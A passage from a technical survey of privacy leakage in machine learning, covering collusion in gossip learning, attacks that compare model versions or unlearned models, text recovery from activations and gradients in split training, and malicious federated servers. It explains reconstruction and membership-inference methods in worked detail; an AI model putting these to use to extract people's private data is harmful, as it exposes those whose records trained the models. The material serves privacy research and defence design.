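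| Nodes | Share colluding | All true weights on the list | Average length of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 | 70% | 92% | 88 |
| 10 | 80% | 100% | 18 |
| 20 | 70% | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 | 80% | 97% | 328 |

A long list of possible combinations leaves the attacker unsure which is right. Knowing the neighbours' identities, or at least how many there are, rules out many of them. Yu and colleagues found that some wrong combinations still produced recognisable pictures. Even with the right weights, the attacker may not know which model belongs to whom. The attacker can recover exact updates only in the first round, when all nodes start from the same parameters. In later rounds, it gets the honest nodes' models but not the parameters they started from.

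Assuming that six of ten nodes collude is extreme for hospitals that joined under their own names, but less so in an open network, where one person can run many nodes.

### Privacy for each pair of nodes

Nodes can also add noise to their updates before sending them. The simplest way to guarantee privacy is to assume that the attacker sees every message in the network, so each node has to rely on its own noise alone. This is local differential privacy, and it requires so much noise that the trained model is much less accurate. The assumption is also too pessimistic, because a real participant sees only a few of the messages.

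Network differential privacy takes the limited view into account. *Muffliato* (2022) uses a pairwise version, in which the privacy loss $\varepsilon(u,v)$ depends on whose data is at stake and on who is looking. The inequality is the usual one, but the datasets differ only in node $u$'s data, and the output is $\text{View}_v$, everything that node $v$ observes:

$$\Pr[\text{View}_v(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon(u,v)}\,\Pr[\text{View}_v(D') \in S]$$

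The published definition uses Rényi divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, because its values are easier to add up over many rounds.

The chain of nodes shows why distance improves privacy. Suppose every node adds equally strong noise to each update. When $u_5$'s update first reaches $u_1$, inside a message from $u_2$, it has shrunk to 1/27 of its original size, while $u_2$ has just added fresh noise at full strength. Later messages carry further traces of the same update, so the privacy analysis has to cover all of these messages together. For distant pairs of nodes, *Muffliato* guarantees a lower loss than a node's average privacy loss, and even for the worst-placed pairs its guarantee is never weaker than local differential privacy.

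*Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks* (2024) applies differential privacy to a single model that travels from node to node along random links. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes between protecting one record and protecting everything a participant holds, which is a much stronger guarantee.

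Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, replaced the separate proofs for each algorithm with a common method. They write everything an attacker observes as

$$O = AG + BZ$$

where $G$ contains all the nodes' gradients over time and $Z$ all their noise. The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the protocol mixes them. If the attacker already knows some gradients or some noise, such as its own, the matching columns become zero. The same formula therefore covers an attacker who sees everything, a single node, and an eavesdropper who sees every message but not the secrets that neighbours share. Because it tracks how the same noise reappears in many messages, it gives tighter guarantees for existing algorithms. Bellet and colleagues also used it to design MAFALDA-SGD, in which each node coordinates its noise across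 rounds, and which outperformed earlier methods in their tests.

How close can this come to training with a trusted central party? Koskela and Kulkarni (2025), in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, compared the two. Suppose $n$ nodes each add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and a trusted party publishes only the average in each of $T$ rounds. The privacy loss then depends on

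$$\frac{\sqrt{T/n}}{\sigma}$$

With local differential privacy, the privacy loss depends on $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, so a network of 100 nodes would need ten times as much noise for the same guarantee as with a trusted party that averages the updates. Koskela and Kulkarni found a condition under which a single observing node learns at most a fixed amount more than it would from the trusted party's averages, regardless of the number of rounds. Anyone who knows the gossip matrix can check this condition.

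In random graphs of 50 nodes with enough links, every sampled pair met the condition. Rings are much worse because information spreads slowly around them. In a ring of 100 nodes with equal weights, by the formula, no two nodes 16 or fewer links apart meet the condition. In a test with 50 nodes learning to recognise handwritten digits, noisy gossip was almost as accurate as central training at $\varepsilon = 2$, even on a sparse graph. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, its accuracy on the sparse graph fell short of central training's.

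The proof covers a fixed graph with symmetric weights and one observing node. It doesn't extend to the training method in that test, because nodes there compute gradients from models the observer never sees. Collusion weakens the protection further, because colluding nodes know the noise they added, so that noise no longer hides anyone from them. In the chain, if $u_2$, $u_3$ and $u_4$ collude with $u_1$, only $u_5$'s own noise and the noise of the nodes beyond it still protect $u_5$.

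## What successive versions of a model reveal

When an operator trains a model on data it holds centrally, outsiders see only the finished model, and often only its answers. They can learn more once the operator releases a second version.

Two successive averages can reveal a record that neither reveals alone. Suppose an operator publishes that 99 records average 50, then adds one record and publishes a new average of 50.4. The 100 records add up to 100 × 50.4 = 5,040 and the original 99 to 99 × 50 = 4,950, so the new record is 90.

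If the operator adds $t$ records to reach a total of $n$, the same subtraction gives the average of the new ones:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{new}} = \frac{n\,\mu_1 - (n-t)\,\mu_0}{t}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the old and new averages. Each new record has a share of $1/t$ in this figure but only $1/n$ in the published one, so small updates expose people more. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, give bounds on how much this helps an observer who wants to know whether a particular record is among the new ones. Take a million records of 1,000 normally distributed measurements each, ten of them new. By their bounds, no test that uses only the final average can be right more than about 53.5% of the time, but a test that uses both averages can be right at least 88% of the time.

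Subtraction also magnifies errors. If the operator had rounded both averages to whole numbers, the observer would have calculated 50 instead of 90. Neural networks have a similar source of error, since retraining on the same data from a new random start gives a slightly different model.

### Phrases that became more likely

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, compared two snapshots of a language model. Their observer can give both snapshots any text and read the probability of every possible next word, but doesn't have the parameters. It ranks phrases by their differential score, which adds up the rise in each word's probability:

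$$DS(t_1 \dots t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( p_{\text{new}}(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}) - p_{\text{old}}(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}) \Big)$$

Suppose the old model gives the words of a three-word phrase probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and the new model gives them 0.01, 0.60 and 0.85. The phrase's score is the sum of the increases, 0 + 0.58 + 0.80 = 1.38, out of a possible 3. A relative version divides each increase by the old probability, which makes it less affected by random differences between training runs. The observer can't try every phrase, so it builds candidates one word at a time and keeps those with the highest scores.

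Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted invented five-word phrases in 20 million tokens of comments from the discussion site Reddit. Their search recovered a phrase made of rare words even when the planted text made up only about one token in a million. Phrases that began with common words had to be repeated many more times to be recovered, because the search tends to drop them early.

Researchers retrained a language model on its original training comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Given the word "Turkey", a search that compared the old and new models returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. This phrase occurs six times in the messages and never in the comments. A search of the new model alone didn't list it among the top 10,000 results. But "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", which occurs twice, came near the top of the comparison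 search only when the observer already knew all but the last word.

Without a starting word, the search found phrases on the newsgroup's subject, but some of them, such as "Partition of northern Israel", don't appear in the messages. An observer with no other information therefore learns the topic but can't be sure of the wording.

Adding many records at once makes each one hard to detect in an average, but the planted phrases were still detectable. One phrase scored 3.04 both when it was the only addition and when the operator retrained from scratch with enough extra comments to double the dataset. This is probably because every record moves an average, while unrelated comments hardly affect the probability of an odd phrase. Continuing to train the old model on only the new data exposed the phrase slightly more, with scores between 3.25 and 3.56.

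Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried three defences:

- **Differential privacy.** On a smaller dataset, DP-SGD reduced a phrase's score from 3.94 to almost zero. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 13% at $\varepsilon = 111$, and to 12% at $\varepsilon = 5$.
- **Further training on public text.** The operator trains on the private text, then on other text, and releases only the last version. This reduced one phrase's score from 3.27 to 0.26.
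- **Shorter answers.** The new model returns only its few most likely next words. The phrases that the search found were then less specific to the private messages, and the answers that users did receive were no worse.

Returning fewer predictions would suit a phone keyboard that shows three suggestions, but only if the phone's owner can't open the model file and read the other probabilities.

### Working backwards from changed answers

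A classifier returns only a few probabilities per query, which gives an observer less information. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) showed that even these answers reveal something about the new data. Their observer sends the same 100 pictures to a model before and after an update. For a model with ten categories, this gives 1,000 changes in probability. The observer also trains its own copy of the model on similar data and updates it in 10,000 different ways. It then trains a neural network to infer the new records from the changes they caused.

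When the model was updated on a single small colour picture, this network identified the picture's category 96% of the time. Its reconstruction had less than half the squared pixel error of a random picture from the same category. When the update used 100 new pictures, the network identified their most common category 29% of the time, almost three times the rate from guessing. Its reconstructions were 20% closer to the originals than a set of typical pictures chosen without using the model.

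The reconstructed pictures are fairly blurry likenesses. One hundred colour pictures contain 307,200 numbers and the observer has only 1,000, so most of the detail must come from the similar pictures the observer trained on. The updates also used only new data. When Salem and colleagues added noise to the model's answers, the category guesses became less accurate, but the reconstruction of 100 pictures did not get worse.

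### Membership over repeated updates

An observer that already has a record can better judge whether it was used in an update by comparing the model's loss on it before and after. Suppose an ordinary picture of a shirt has a loss of 0.1 both before and after an update, while the loss of an unusual picture falls from 2.0 to 1.2. A test on the final model alone would flag the ordinary picture as a member because its loss is lower, but the change in loss suggests that the unusual picture was in the update.

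Jagielski and colleagues combine the two losses by taking either their difference or their ratio, and the better choice depends on the model. If the loss is a squared distance, a single training step on a record multiplies its loss by $(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the ratio identifies the record exactly. If the loss is a plain distance, the step subtracts $\eta$ from the loss, so the difference identifies the record exactly. They also prove that, under realistic assumptions, an observer who knows only whether each version classified the record correctly gains nothing from the old version.

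The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the smallest updates, 1% of the original data or less. Guessing would give 50%. The operator continued training either on the new records alone or on all the data.

| Data | New records only: final version | New records only: both versions | All data: final version | All data: both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures | 53 | 72 | 52 | 63 |
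| Small colour pictures | 53 | 68 | 59 | 63 |
| Shopping histories | 51 | 58 | 51 | 55 |
| Film reviews | 50 | 63 | 50 | 58 |

A stronger score, which adjusts for how hard each record is to classify, raised accuracy on the clothing pictures to 79% for an update of ten pictures and 70% for an update of 320. Training on all the data was usually safer for small updates, and training on the new records alone for large ones, but the crossover point differed between datasets.

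These attacks also identify some members with fair confidence. In one test on clothing pictures, the observer found 24% of all members, and 86% of the records it flagged were members. Members and non-members were equally common, so the false-positive rate was about 4%, which is still too high for the attack to be useful when members are rare.

Over several updates, the observer can also try to work out when a record arrived, which might show when a patient fell ill. After eight updates on the colour pictures, the observer correctly determined both whether and when a record had arrived for 38% of records, compared with 6% for random guessing.

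New kinds of data increase the risk. Jagielski and colleagues trained a model to tell animals from vehicles using cats and aeroplanes, then updated it with birds and cars. As the change became more abrupt, the attack's accuracy rose from 56% to 69%. With a change from cats to dogs and from cars to trucks, accuracy instead fell from 69% to 56%. The original model already classified dogs and trucks well, so the update didn't have to fit the new pictures closely. People whose data differ most from the earlier data are therefore the most exposed.

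### Deletion exposes the person who leaves

Data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask an operator to delete their data. Machine unlearning also removes the data's effect on a trained model, and the most thorough method is to retrain without the deleted record. An observer with both versions can compare them to learn about that record. This is the reverse of the averaging example, since the observer can work out the deleted record from the average of all 100 records and the average of the remaining 99.

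Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested this with an observer that queries both versions with the same record. The observer trains a separate classifier on its own models to predict from the two outputs whether the operator deleted that record. The table compares this attack with an ordinary membership test on the original model by area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

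| Model and data | Original model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census records | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression, location check-ins | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| DenseNet, small colour pictures | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The models in the first two rows hardly overfit, so an ordinary test revealed nothing about their members. Deleting a record made that record easy to detect. Deleting ten records at once from 5,000 reduced the AUC for the logistic regression from 0.97 to 0.84, and replacing ten with new ones reduced it only to 0.94. Returning only the probability of the most likely category barely affected the attack. Returning the category without a probability stopped it almost completely, although Chen and colleagues warn that an observer may be able to estimate the missing probabilities from many queries.

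Earlier work found little added risk for the people whose data remained after a deletion, with an attack AUC below 0.6. More recent attacks target those people directly. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) notes that anyone who requests a deletion typically has access to the model from both before and after it, and finds that this access makes the remaining members significantly easier to identify. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) separates deleted, remaining and never-used records, and finds added risk for the remaining ones across five unlearning algorithms and six datasets.

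An observer that also has the parameters may not need to hold the record at all. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) distinguishes detecting a deletion from reconstructing the deleted example, which is harder. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, achieved near-perfect reconstruction for linear regression, one of the simplest models. If $\beta^+$ are the parameters with the record $x$ and $\beta^-$ those without it, then

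$$C\,(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = \alpha\, x$$

Here $\alpha$ is an unknown number, and the matrix $C$ describes how the features vary together in the training data. The observer estimates $C$ from public data of the same kind. Suppose each record has one feature, followed by a constant 1 for the bias term. The estimate of $C$ has the rows $(5, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$, and the parameters changed by $(0.02, -0.03)$. Multiplying the estimate by this change gives $(0.04, 0.01)$. The last entry has to be 1, so the observer divides by 0.01 and gets $(4, 1)$, which means the deleted person's value was 4.

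For other models, Bertran and colleagues show that a similar calculation gives approximately the gradient of the deleted record. Releasing both versions is therefore roughly the same as publishing that gradient, which makes the attacks in the earlier sections possible. The researchers retrained the model fully for every test, so the leak doesn't come from careless deletion.

### Deleted text in language models

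Fully retraining a language model is expensive, but Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found that even this doesn't protect deleted text from an observer with the old version. Their observer knows how a text begins and wants the rest. It chooses each next word using both models' probabilities:

$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,\big(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}\big)$$

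With $w = 2$, this ranks words by $p_{\text{old}}^2 / p_{\text{new}}$. Suppose that after a patient's name, the old model gives "cough" a probability of 0.5 and "asthma" 0.4, and the retrained model gives them 0.8 and 0.1. The old model alone would continue with "cough". The combined scores are about 0.31 for "cough" and 1.6 for "asthma", so the observer picks "asthma", which the deletion made much less likely.

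The table shows how often the attack completed deleted texts exactly, in percent. In the first two rows, the observer knew the first half of each text. In the last row, the observer knew details such as a patient's name and birth date, and the records were synthetic.

| Deleted text and model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
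| News, Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Medical records | 0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

Comparing versions helps the observer, but in two of the three rows most of the leak comes from the old model. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as the operator deleted weakened the attack only slightly.

Instead of retraining, many operators adjust the existing model, for example with training steps that raise the loss on the text to be deleted. *TRACE* (October 2026) shows that this approximate unlearning can expose much more. The observer has the parameters of both versions but none of the deleted text. The rows of the embedding table that changed reveal the deleted text's vocabulary, much as an embedding gradient does. The observer then builds sentences from those words, favouring ones that the old model predicts well and the new one predicts badly.

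An attack that compares a model before and after unlearning recovered 90% to 96% of the deleted texts word for word across six unlearning methods. The texts were short passages about invented authors, which the operator deleted from Llama 2 7B eight at a time. When the operator deleted 128 at once, the attack still recovered more than 70%. Compressing the new model to four bits per parameter made no real difference. On news texts deleted from a smaller model, the attack recovered 76% with the parameters and 55% with only the probabilities from both versions.

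*TRACE* was much less effective against full retraining, though it still recovered a small fraction of texts exactly. This is probably because retraining changes the whole model, while approximate unlearning concentrates its changes on the deleted text. Approximate unlearning takes less computation, but it may reveal more about the deleted data.

These results come from models trained for several passes over the private text. On the smaller model, TRACE's exact recovery rose from 51% after four passes to 84% after six. A text that appeared once in a huge training set would probably be much harder to recover. The language-model experiments also compare only one pair of versions at a time, so they don't show how the risk builds up over a long series of updates.

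### Who has two versions

People who download open models have the fullest access. They can keep every version, and an operator can't recall their copies after a deletion request. A public model can also serve as the earlier version in a comparison. When a company fine-tunes one on its own emails, an employee with access to the fine-tuned model can compare the two, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out.

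Phone users receive new keyboard models regularly, and some install them late, so old and new versions circulate at the same time. Operators often keep old versions for audits or in case an update goes wrong, which gives their staff, or an intruder, the access TRACE needs.

Customers of an online service usually lose access to the old version when the operator replaces it, so they can compare the new version only with answers they saved earlier. Saved answers are enough for Updates-Leak, which always sends the same queries, and for a membership test on a record the customer had already submitted. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also have saved a language model's probabilities during an earlier extraction attempt. But the phrase searches choose each query based on both models' answers, so saved answers help only with phrases the observer has already tried. Customers have even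 less to compare if the service returns text without probabilities.

Updates can be frequent, as in Jagielski and colleagues' examples of a news recommender that retrains daily and a product recommender that retrains weekly. Combining several updates or deletions into one release gives observers fewer and larger changes to compare, but it leaves the model less current and makes people wait longer for their deletion. Combining them also doesn't reliably hide an unusual phrase. A separate privacy guarantee for each version isn't enough either, because the noise has to account for everything the operator releases.

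## What machines see when one training job is divided among them

The messages that machines exchange during a shared training job matter for privacy when the machines have different owners, as when several banks train a model together, a company rents servers from strangers, or volunteers contribute graphics cards over the internet.

Large jobs usually divide the work in two ways at once. In data parallelism, every machine has a copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the data. The machines then add up their gradients. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the machine that holds the next layers.

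### Adding up gradients around a ring

The simplest way to add up gradients is for every machine to send its own to all the others, so every machine sees every individual gradient. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a guide to the network traffic of language models, calls this inefficient and describes the usual alternative, ring all-reduce. Each machine cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are machines and exchanges pieces only with its two neighbours. According to *Horovod* (2018), which describes a software library for distributed training, $N$ machines finish in $2(N-1)$ rounds.

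Gragera Garcés and Pira (2026) step through the three-worker case in *Quantum ring all-reduce*. Suppose each piece is a single number, and worker A has the gradient (2, 5, 1), B has (4, 1, 3) and C has (3, 2, 6). The gradients sum to (9, 8, 10).

| Round | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (A's own piece 1) | 1 (B's own piece 2) | 6 (C's own piece 3) |
| 2 | 7 (A + C, piece 3) | 6 (A + B, piece 1) | 3 (B + C, piece 2) |
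| 3 | 8 (total, piece 2) | 10 (total, piece 3) | 9 (total, piece 1) |
| 4 | 9 (total, piece 1) | 8 (total, piece 2) | 10 (total, piece 3) |

B sees more than the total. In round 1 it receives A's own first piece, 2. When the total for that piece, 9, arrives, B subtracts its own 4 and A's 2 and learns that C's piece was 3. For each of the other two pieces, B learns only that A's and C's values add up to 7. In a ring of $N$ machines, each machine learns one $N$th of the gradient of each of its two neighbors in the same way.

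Two colluding machines can learn far more if they are on either side of a victim in the ring. One sends the victim every partial sum it receives, and the other receives every sum it passes on, so together they can subtract the first set of sums from the second to get the victim's entire gradient. Two colluders are enough however many machines are in the ring, whereas a server behind secure aggregation would need the updates of all the other clients. An eavesdropper on every link could do the same subtraction, so the links need encryption.

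In ring all-reduce, a single curious machine in a large ring gets only a small piece of each neighbour's gradient, so *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) overstated the risk from such a machine when it warned that any participant could steal training data from its neighbours. But a small piece may be enough if it covers the right layer. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tested attackers who saw only the gradient of a transformer's first layer, or of one component of that layer, and found that this restriction alone did not eliminate the leak.

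*MYSTIKO* (Jayaram, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents an encrypted ring for private data, such as the customer records of a bank whose national subsidiaries may not send them abroad. Each participant encrypts its pieces with a common public key, using a scheme that lets the others add encrypted numbers without reading them. A coordinator holds the private key and decrypts only the totals. With 20 participants, communication took about a thirteenth as long as it did with an established secure-computation protocol. The participants must trust the coordinator not to collude with any of them, because a participant with the private key could read the raw piece that its neighbour sends.

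### Recovering text from activations

In pipeline parallelism, each machine runs some of the model's layers and sends their output, called activations, to the next machine. In a language model, the activations are a list of numbers for every token. After the last machine computes the loss, each earlier machine receives gradients from the one after it, which measure how the loss would change if the activations it sent were slightly different. Split learning uses the same arrangement to protect privacy. A client keeps its text and runs the first few layers, and a server runs the rest.

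An observer who knows the early layers can recover the text by trying words until the activations match. Suppose the vocabulary has three words with the vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "sat". The client's layers double each word's vector and add half of the previous word's vector. For the text "cat sat", the client sends (2, 0) and (2.5, 2). Only "cat" produces (2, 0) as the first word. After "cat", the three words would produce (2.5, 0), (0.5, 2) and (2.5, 2), so the next word is "sat". Each token has its own activation, so large batches don't obscure the text as they do when gradients are summed.

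In practice, the observer may have only an approximate copy of the early layers, because the client changes them during training. Politis and Pappas (2026) tested how much this matters in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*. Their client fine-tuned GPT-2, which has twelve layers, on 128 short passages and ran the first three or six layers itself. The observer only read the traffic and used the original, public GPT-2 weights. It learned a linear map from activations back to words using 32 public passages, then used the map to pick 32 candidate words for each position. It built the text from left to right, keeping the words whose recomputed activations best matched the observed ones.

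The table shows the percentage recovered from 256 other passages of 32 tokens each.

| Client's layers | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, activations and gradients | Whole passages, activations only | Whole passages, activations and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 43.1 | 55.5 |
| 6 | 94.2 | 97.4 | 13.7 | 37.8 |

With six layers on the client's side, the activations alone revealed 94% of the tokens. Adding the gradients raised this by only three percentage points but nearly tripled the share of passages recovered without error, because a single wrong token counts as an error in the whole passage. The models were small and the texts short, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models or longer texts.

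The observer in a pipeline may also be further from the text. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, divided the fine-tuning of three language models into six stages and made the third stage honest-but-curious. It could not see the layers in the first two stages, so it ran public text through the same layers of the original model. It then trained a second language model to turn the resulting activations back into text, and used that model on the activations it received during the real fine-tuning.

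The private data were invented personal records. The next table gives the percentage of items recovered exactly by the attack and by the better of two methods that prompt the finished model to reveal the records.

| Model | Emails, from activations | Emails, from the finished model | Phone numbers, from activations | Phone numbers, from the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 55 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
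| Bloom-7B1 | 62 | 18 | 42 | 1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 42 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The attack also recovered at least 95% of birthdays, but at most 17% of long random identifiers. It works because fine-tuning changes the early layers very little. In those layers, the original and fine-tuned models gave almost identical activations for the same text. The attacker has to know what kind of model it is attacking. When Dai and colleagues built the second model on a different architecture from the victim's, its output became mostly useless.

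### Does a deeper split protect the text?

Each layer mixes information from earlier words into a token's activation, which makes the token harder to recognise. Later layers also change more during fine-tuning, so the observer's copy of the model becomes less accurate. Dai and colleagues found that their attack weakened as the curious stage moved towards the output, though it still recovered part of the text. *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) trained a separate inversion network for each possible split of three sizes of GPT-2 and found that deeper splits leaked less. The same was true of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

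That work explains the decline by the principle that further processing can't add information about the text. But further processing doesn't have to remove much either. The inversion networks were given each activation separately, without the words before it, so some of the decline may come from the weakness of the attack. Politis and Pappas also tested SipIt, which tries words in order as in the "cat sat" example. Averaged over two copies of the client's layers, it recovered 98.2% of tokens after three layers and 96.7% after six, so the three extra layers hardly helped against an observer who used the context.

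A deeper split can also reduce model quality. In another experiment, Politis and Pappas had the server train only a block of consecutive layers in GPT-2, while both sides rounded their messages to eight bits. Starting the block at the fourth layer leaked only a fraction as much as starting it earlier, but model quality fell several times as much.

Added noise is another possible defence. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, searched for an input whose activations match the ones the server received, much as gradient matching does with gradients. Their reconstructions remained accurate when the client added random noise or set some activations to zero. Noise worked better when the client aimed it in the directions that cause the largest reconstruction errors.

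### Labels in the returned gradient

Split training can also divide one dataset between two firms. Suppose a bank knows its customers' spending habits and an insurer knows which of them made fraudulent claims. The bank runs the early layers and sends activations $h$. The insurer runs the last layers, which give each customer a score $s$ and a probability of fraud $p$, and returns the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = (p - y)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial h}$$

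where $y$ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. If 1% of customers are fraudulent, an untrained model soon learns to give everyone a probability of about 0.01. The factor $p - y$ is then 0.01 for an honest customer and −0.99 for a fraudulent one. If the other factor is similar for all customers, the gradients of the fraudulent ones are 99 times as long. The bank can identify them by sorting the gradients by length, although the insurer never sent it a label. When fraud is common, the lengths differ less, but the factor still has opposite signs for the two groups, so their gradients tend to point in opposite directions.

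In language models, the labels are the text itself. As *Gradient Mirage* (2026) explains, the correct answer at each position is the next token, so a client that gave the server its labels would give away its text. Clients therefore often keep the last layers as well as the first and let the server train only the middle. The server still receives gradients from the client's last layers. Apart from a rescaling step, the gradient at the model's final vector for a position is

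$$\sum_v p_v\, e_v - e_{\text{next}}$$

where $e_v$ is the output vector of token $v$ and $p_v$ is its predicted probability. If the model did not expect the next token, the negative of this gradient points towards that token's vector. The gradient changes as it passes back through the layers, but much of this signal survives.

Politis and Pappas recovered 24% of the tokens from the returned gradient alone when the model was split after layer three, and 50% when it was split after layer six, where the gradient had passed back through fewer layers. A deeper split therefore makes the text harder to recover from the activations but easier to recover from the gradients.

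An observer can also guess labels by computing the gradient that each candidate label would produce and keeping the one that best matches the gradient it received, according to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). It needs a substitute for the client's last layers. It can often use the last layers of the original public model, because fine-tuning doesn't change them much, or it can train its own with a few labelled examples.

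The returned gradient can also undo a defence. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026) audits a split-training system that mixed decoys in with the client's real activations. Anyone watching the traffic could use the returned gradients to identify and discard the decoys, because decoys that have no effect on the loss have a gradient of exactly zero.

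Politis and Pappas tested a version that avoids this problem by blending every activation with a decoy, in a mix of 75% real and 25% decoy. The observer then recovered almost no passage perfectly, but it still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and about 95% of the numbers. The share of names it recovered fell to between 48% and 66%. The defence also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting new text, by 27% to 32%. Adding noise to the gradient alone did little, and even noise as large as the gradient lowered the observer's score only from 97.4% to 96.8%.

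### Training over the internet

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which volunteers contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, to train an 8.6-billion-parameter language model called Pluralis-8B. The model was split into seven stages. Volunteers could hold only the middle ones, while the operator, Pluralis Research, ran the first stage, which receives the tokens, and the last, which compares predictions with the actual next tokens.

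A contributor received activations for individual pieces of text, compressed about a hundredfold, and later the matching gradients. To keep copies of a stage similar, contributors regularly sent part of their parameters to the operator's machines and got back only the average. The operator therefore saw roughly what a federated server sees, while contributors saw activations but no other contributor's parameters. Inverting the activations would have been harder than in Dai and colleagues' experiments, because the run started from random parameters and so had no public earlier version to stand in for the first stage.

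Participants in the run that produced Covenant-72B could see each other's updates directly (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each participant trained a full copy of the 72-billion-parameter model on its own hardware. After every 30 steps, it uploaded a compressed update to online storage whose location all participants could see, and the others downloaded the updates that a validator selected. Each update kept only one entry in 64 and covered about 11.8 million tokens, far more than the 8,192 dimensions of the model's vectors, so attacks that recover exact text from a single gradient would not work.

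The Covenant-72B training run relied on updates revealing something about the data they were computed from. To catch participants who copied others' work, the validator checked whether an update lowered the loss more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, which is close to a membership test.

Neither run put private data at risk, because both models learned from public web text, as do most models trained by volunteers. The risk arises when someone adapts an existing model to private data on other people's machines. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) proposes a way to fine-tune open models over the internet, with different participants holding different layers. BigScience's *Petals* already lets users load part of a model and fine-tune it while strangers' machines run the other layers. A doctor who used such a network to fine-tune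 a model on patient letters would be sending strangers activations from a model whose original weights are public, which is the situation Dai and colleagues tested.

When whole servers are rented and the training data are stored on them, the servers' owner could read the data directly from memory instead of having to reconstruct them, unless the hardware isolates the program from the owner.

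## When the server interferes instead of only watching

A malicious federated server can send clients any parameters it likes instead of those produced by the previous round of training. A client's gradient depends on the parameters at which it is computed, so the server partly controls how the client's data show up in the update. Interfering adds fairly little to membership inference, where it raised the accuracy of Nasr and colleagues' attack by five to ten percentage points. In reconstruction, however, it can determine whether the attack works at all.

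### What choosing the parameters adds

A passive server can recover an example exactly by division only if some unit happens to respond to that example alone. A server that sets the weights influences which examples each unit responds to, so it can try to make many units respond to just one example each.

The server can also change how much each example contributes to the gradient. In a batch of 100 similar examples, each contributes about 1%. Suppose the server finds parameters at which 99 of them contribute a thousandth of their usual amount. The remaining example then makes up 91% of the gradient, so attacks designed for single examples work again. The client computed the correct gradient on its real data, but for a model that training would never have produced.

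Sums over many clients are also vulnerable, because the server can send each client a different model and so separate the clients' contributions even under secure aggregation.

### Attacks from 2021 to 2026

In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) had the server alter only the shared model's weights. It recovered more than half of the photographs in batches of 100 without any error, and more than 65% of the film reviews in batches of the same size. The server needs a small sample of data similar to the users'. It can target a few users in a few rounds and send everyone else the ordinary model, so the shared model still improves.

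In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl and colleagues (2022) separated the examples in a batch by inserting a module near the model's input. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) consider such insertions easy to spot, because the participants agree on the architecture in advance. Most later attackers therefore left the architecture alone. Some now use machine learning to work out what to alter instead, and one 2025 attack lets the server describe in ordinary language the kind of picture to recover.

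Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, extended weight-only attacks to networks whose first layers are convolutional. There the division recovers only intermediate features, which they turn back into pictures by using the fact that natural images compress well. They ran passive and active attacks on the same small four-layer network. These are average signal-to-noise ratios in decibels for photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection:

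| Attack | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive attack | 19.1 | 19.0 | failed |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 12.9 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Fowl and colleagues | 16.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| ARES | 104.9 | 90.7 | 41.6 |

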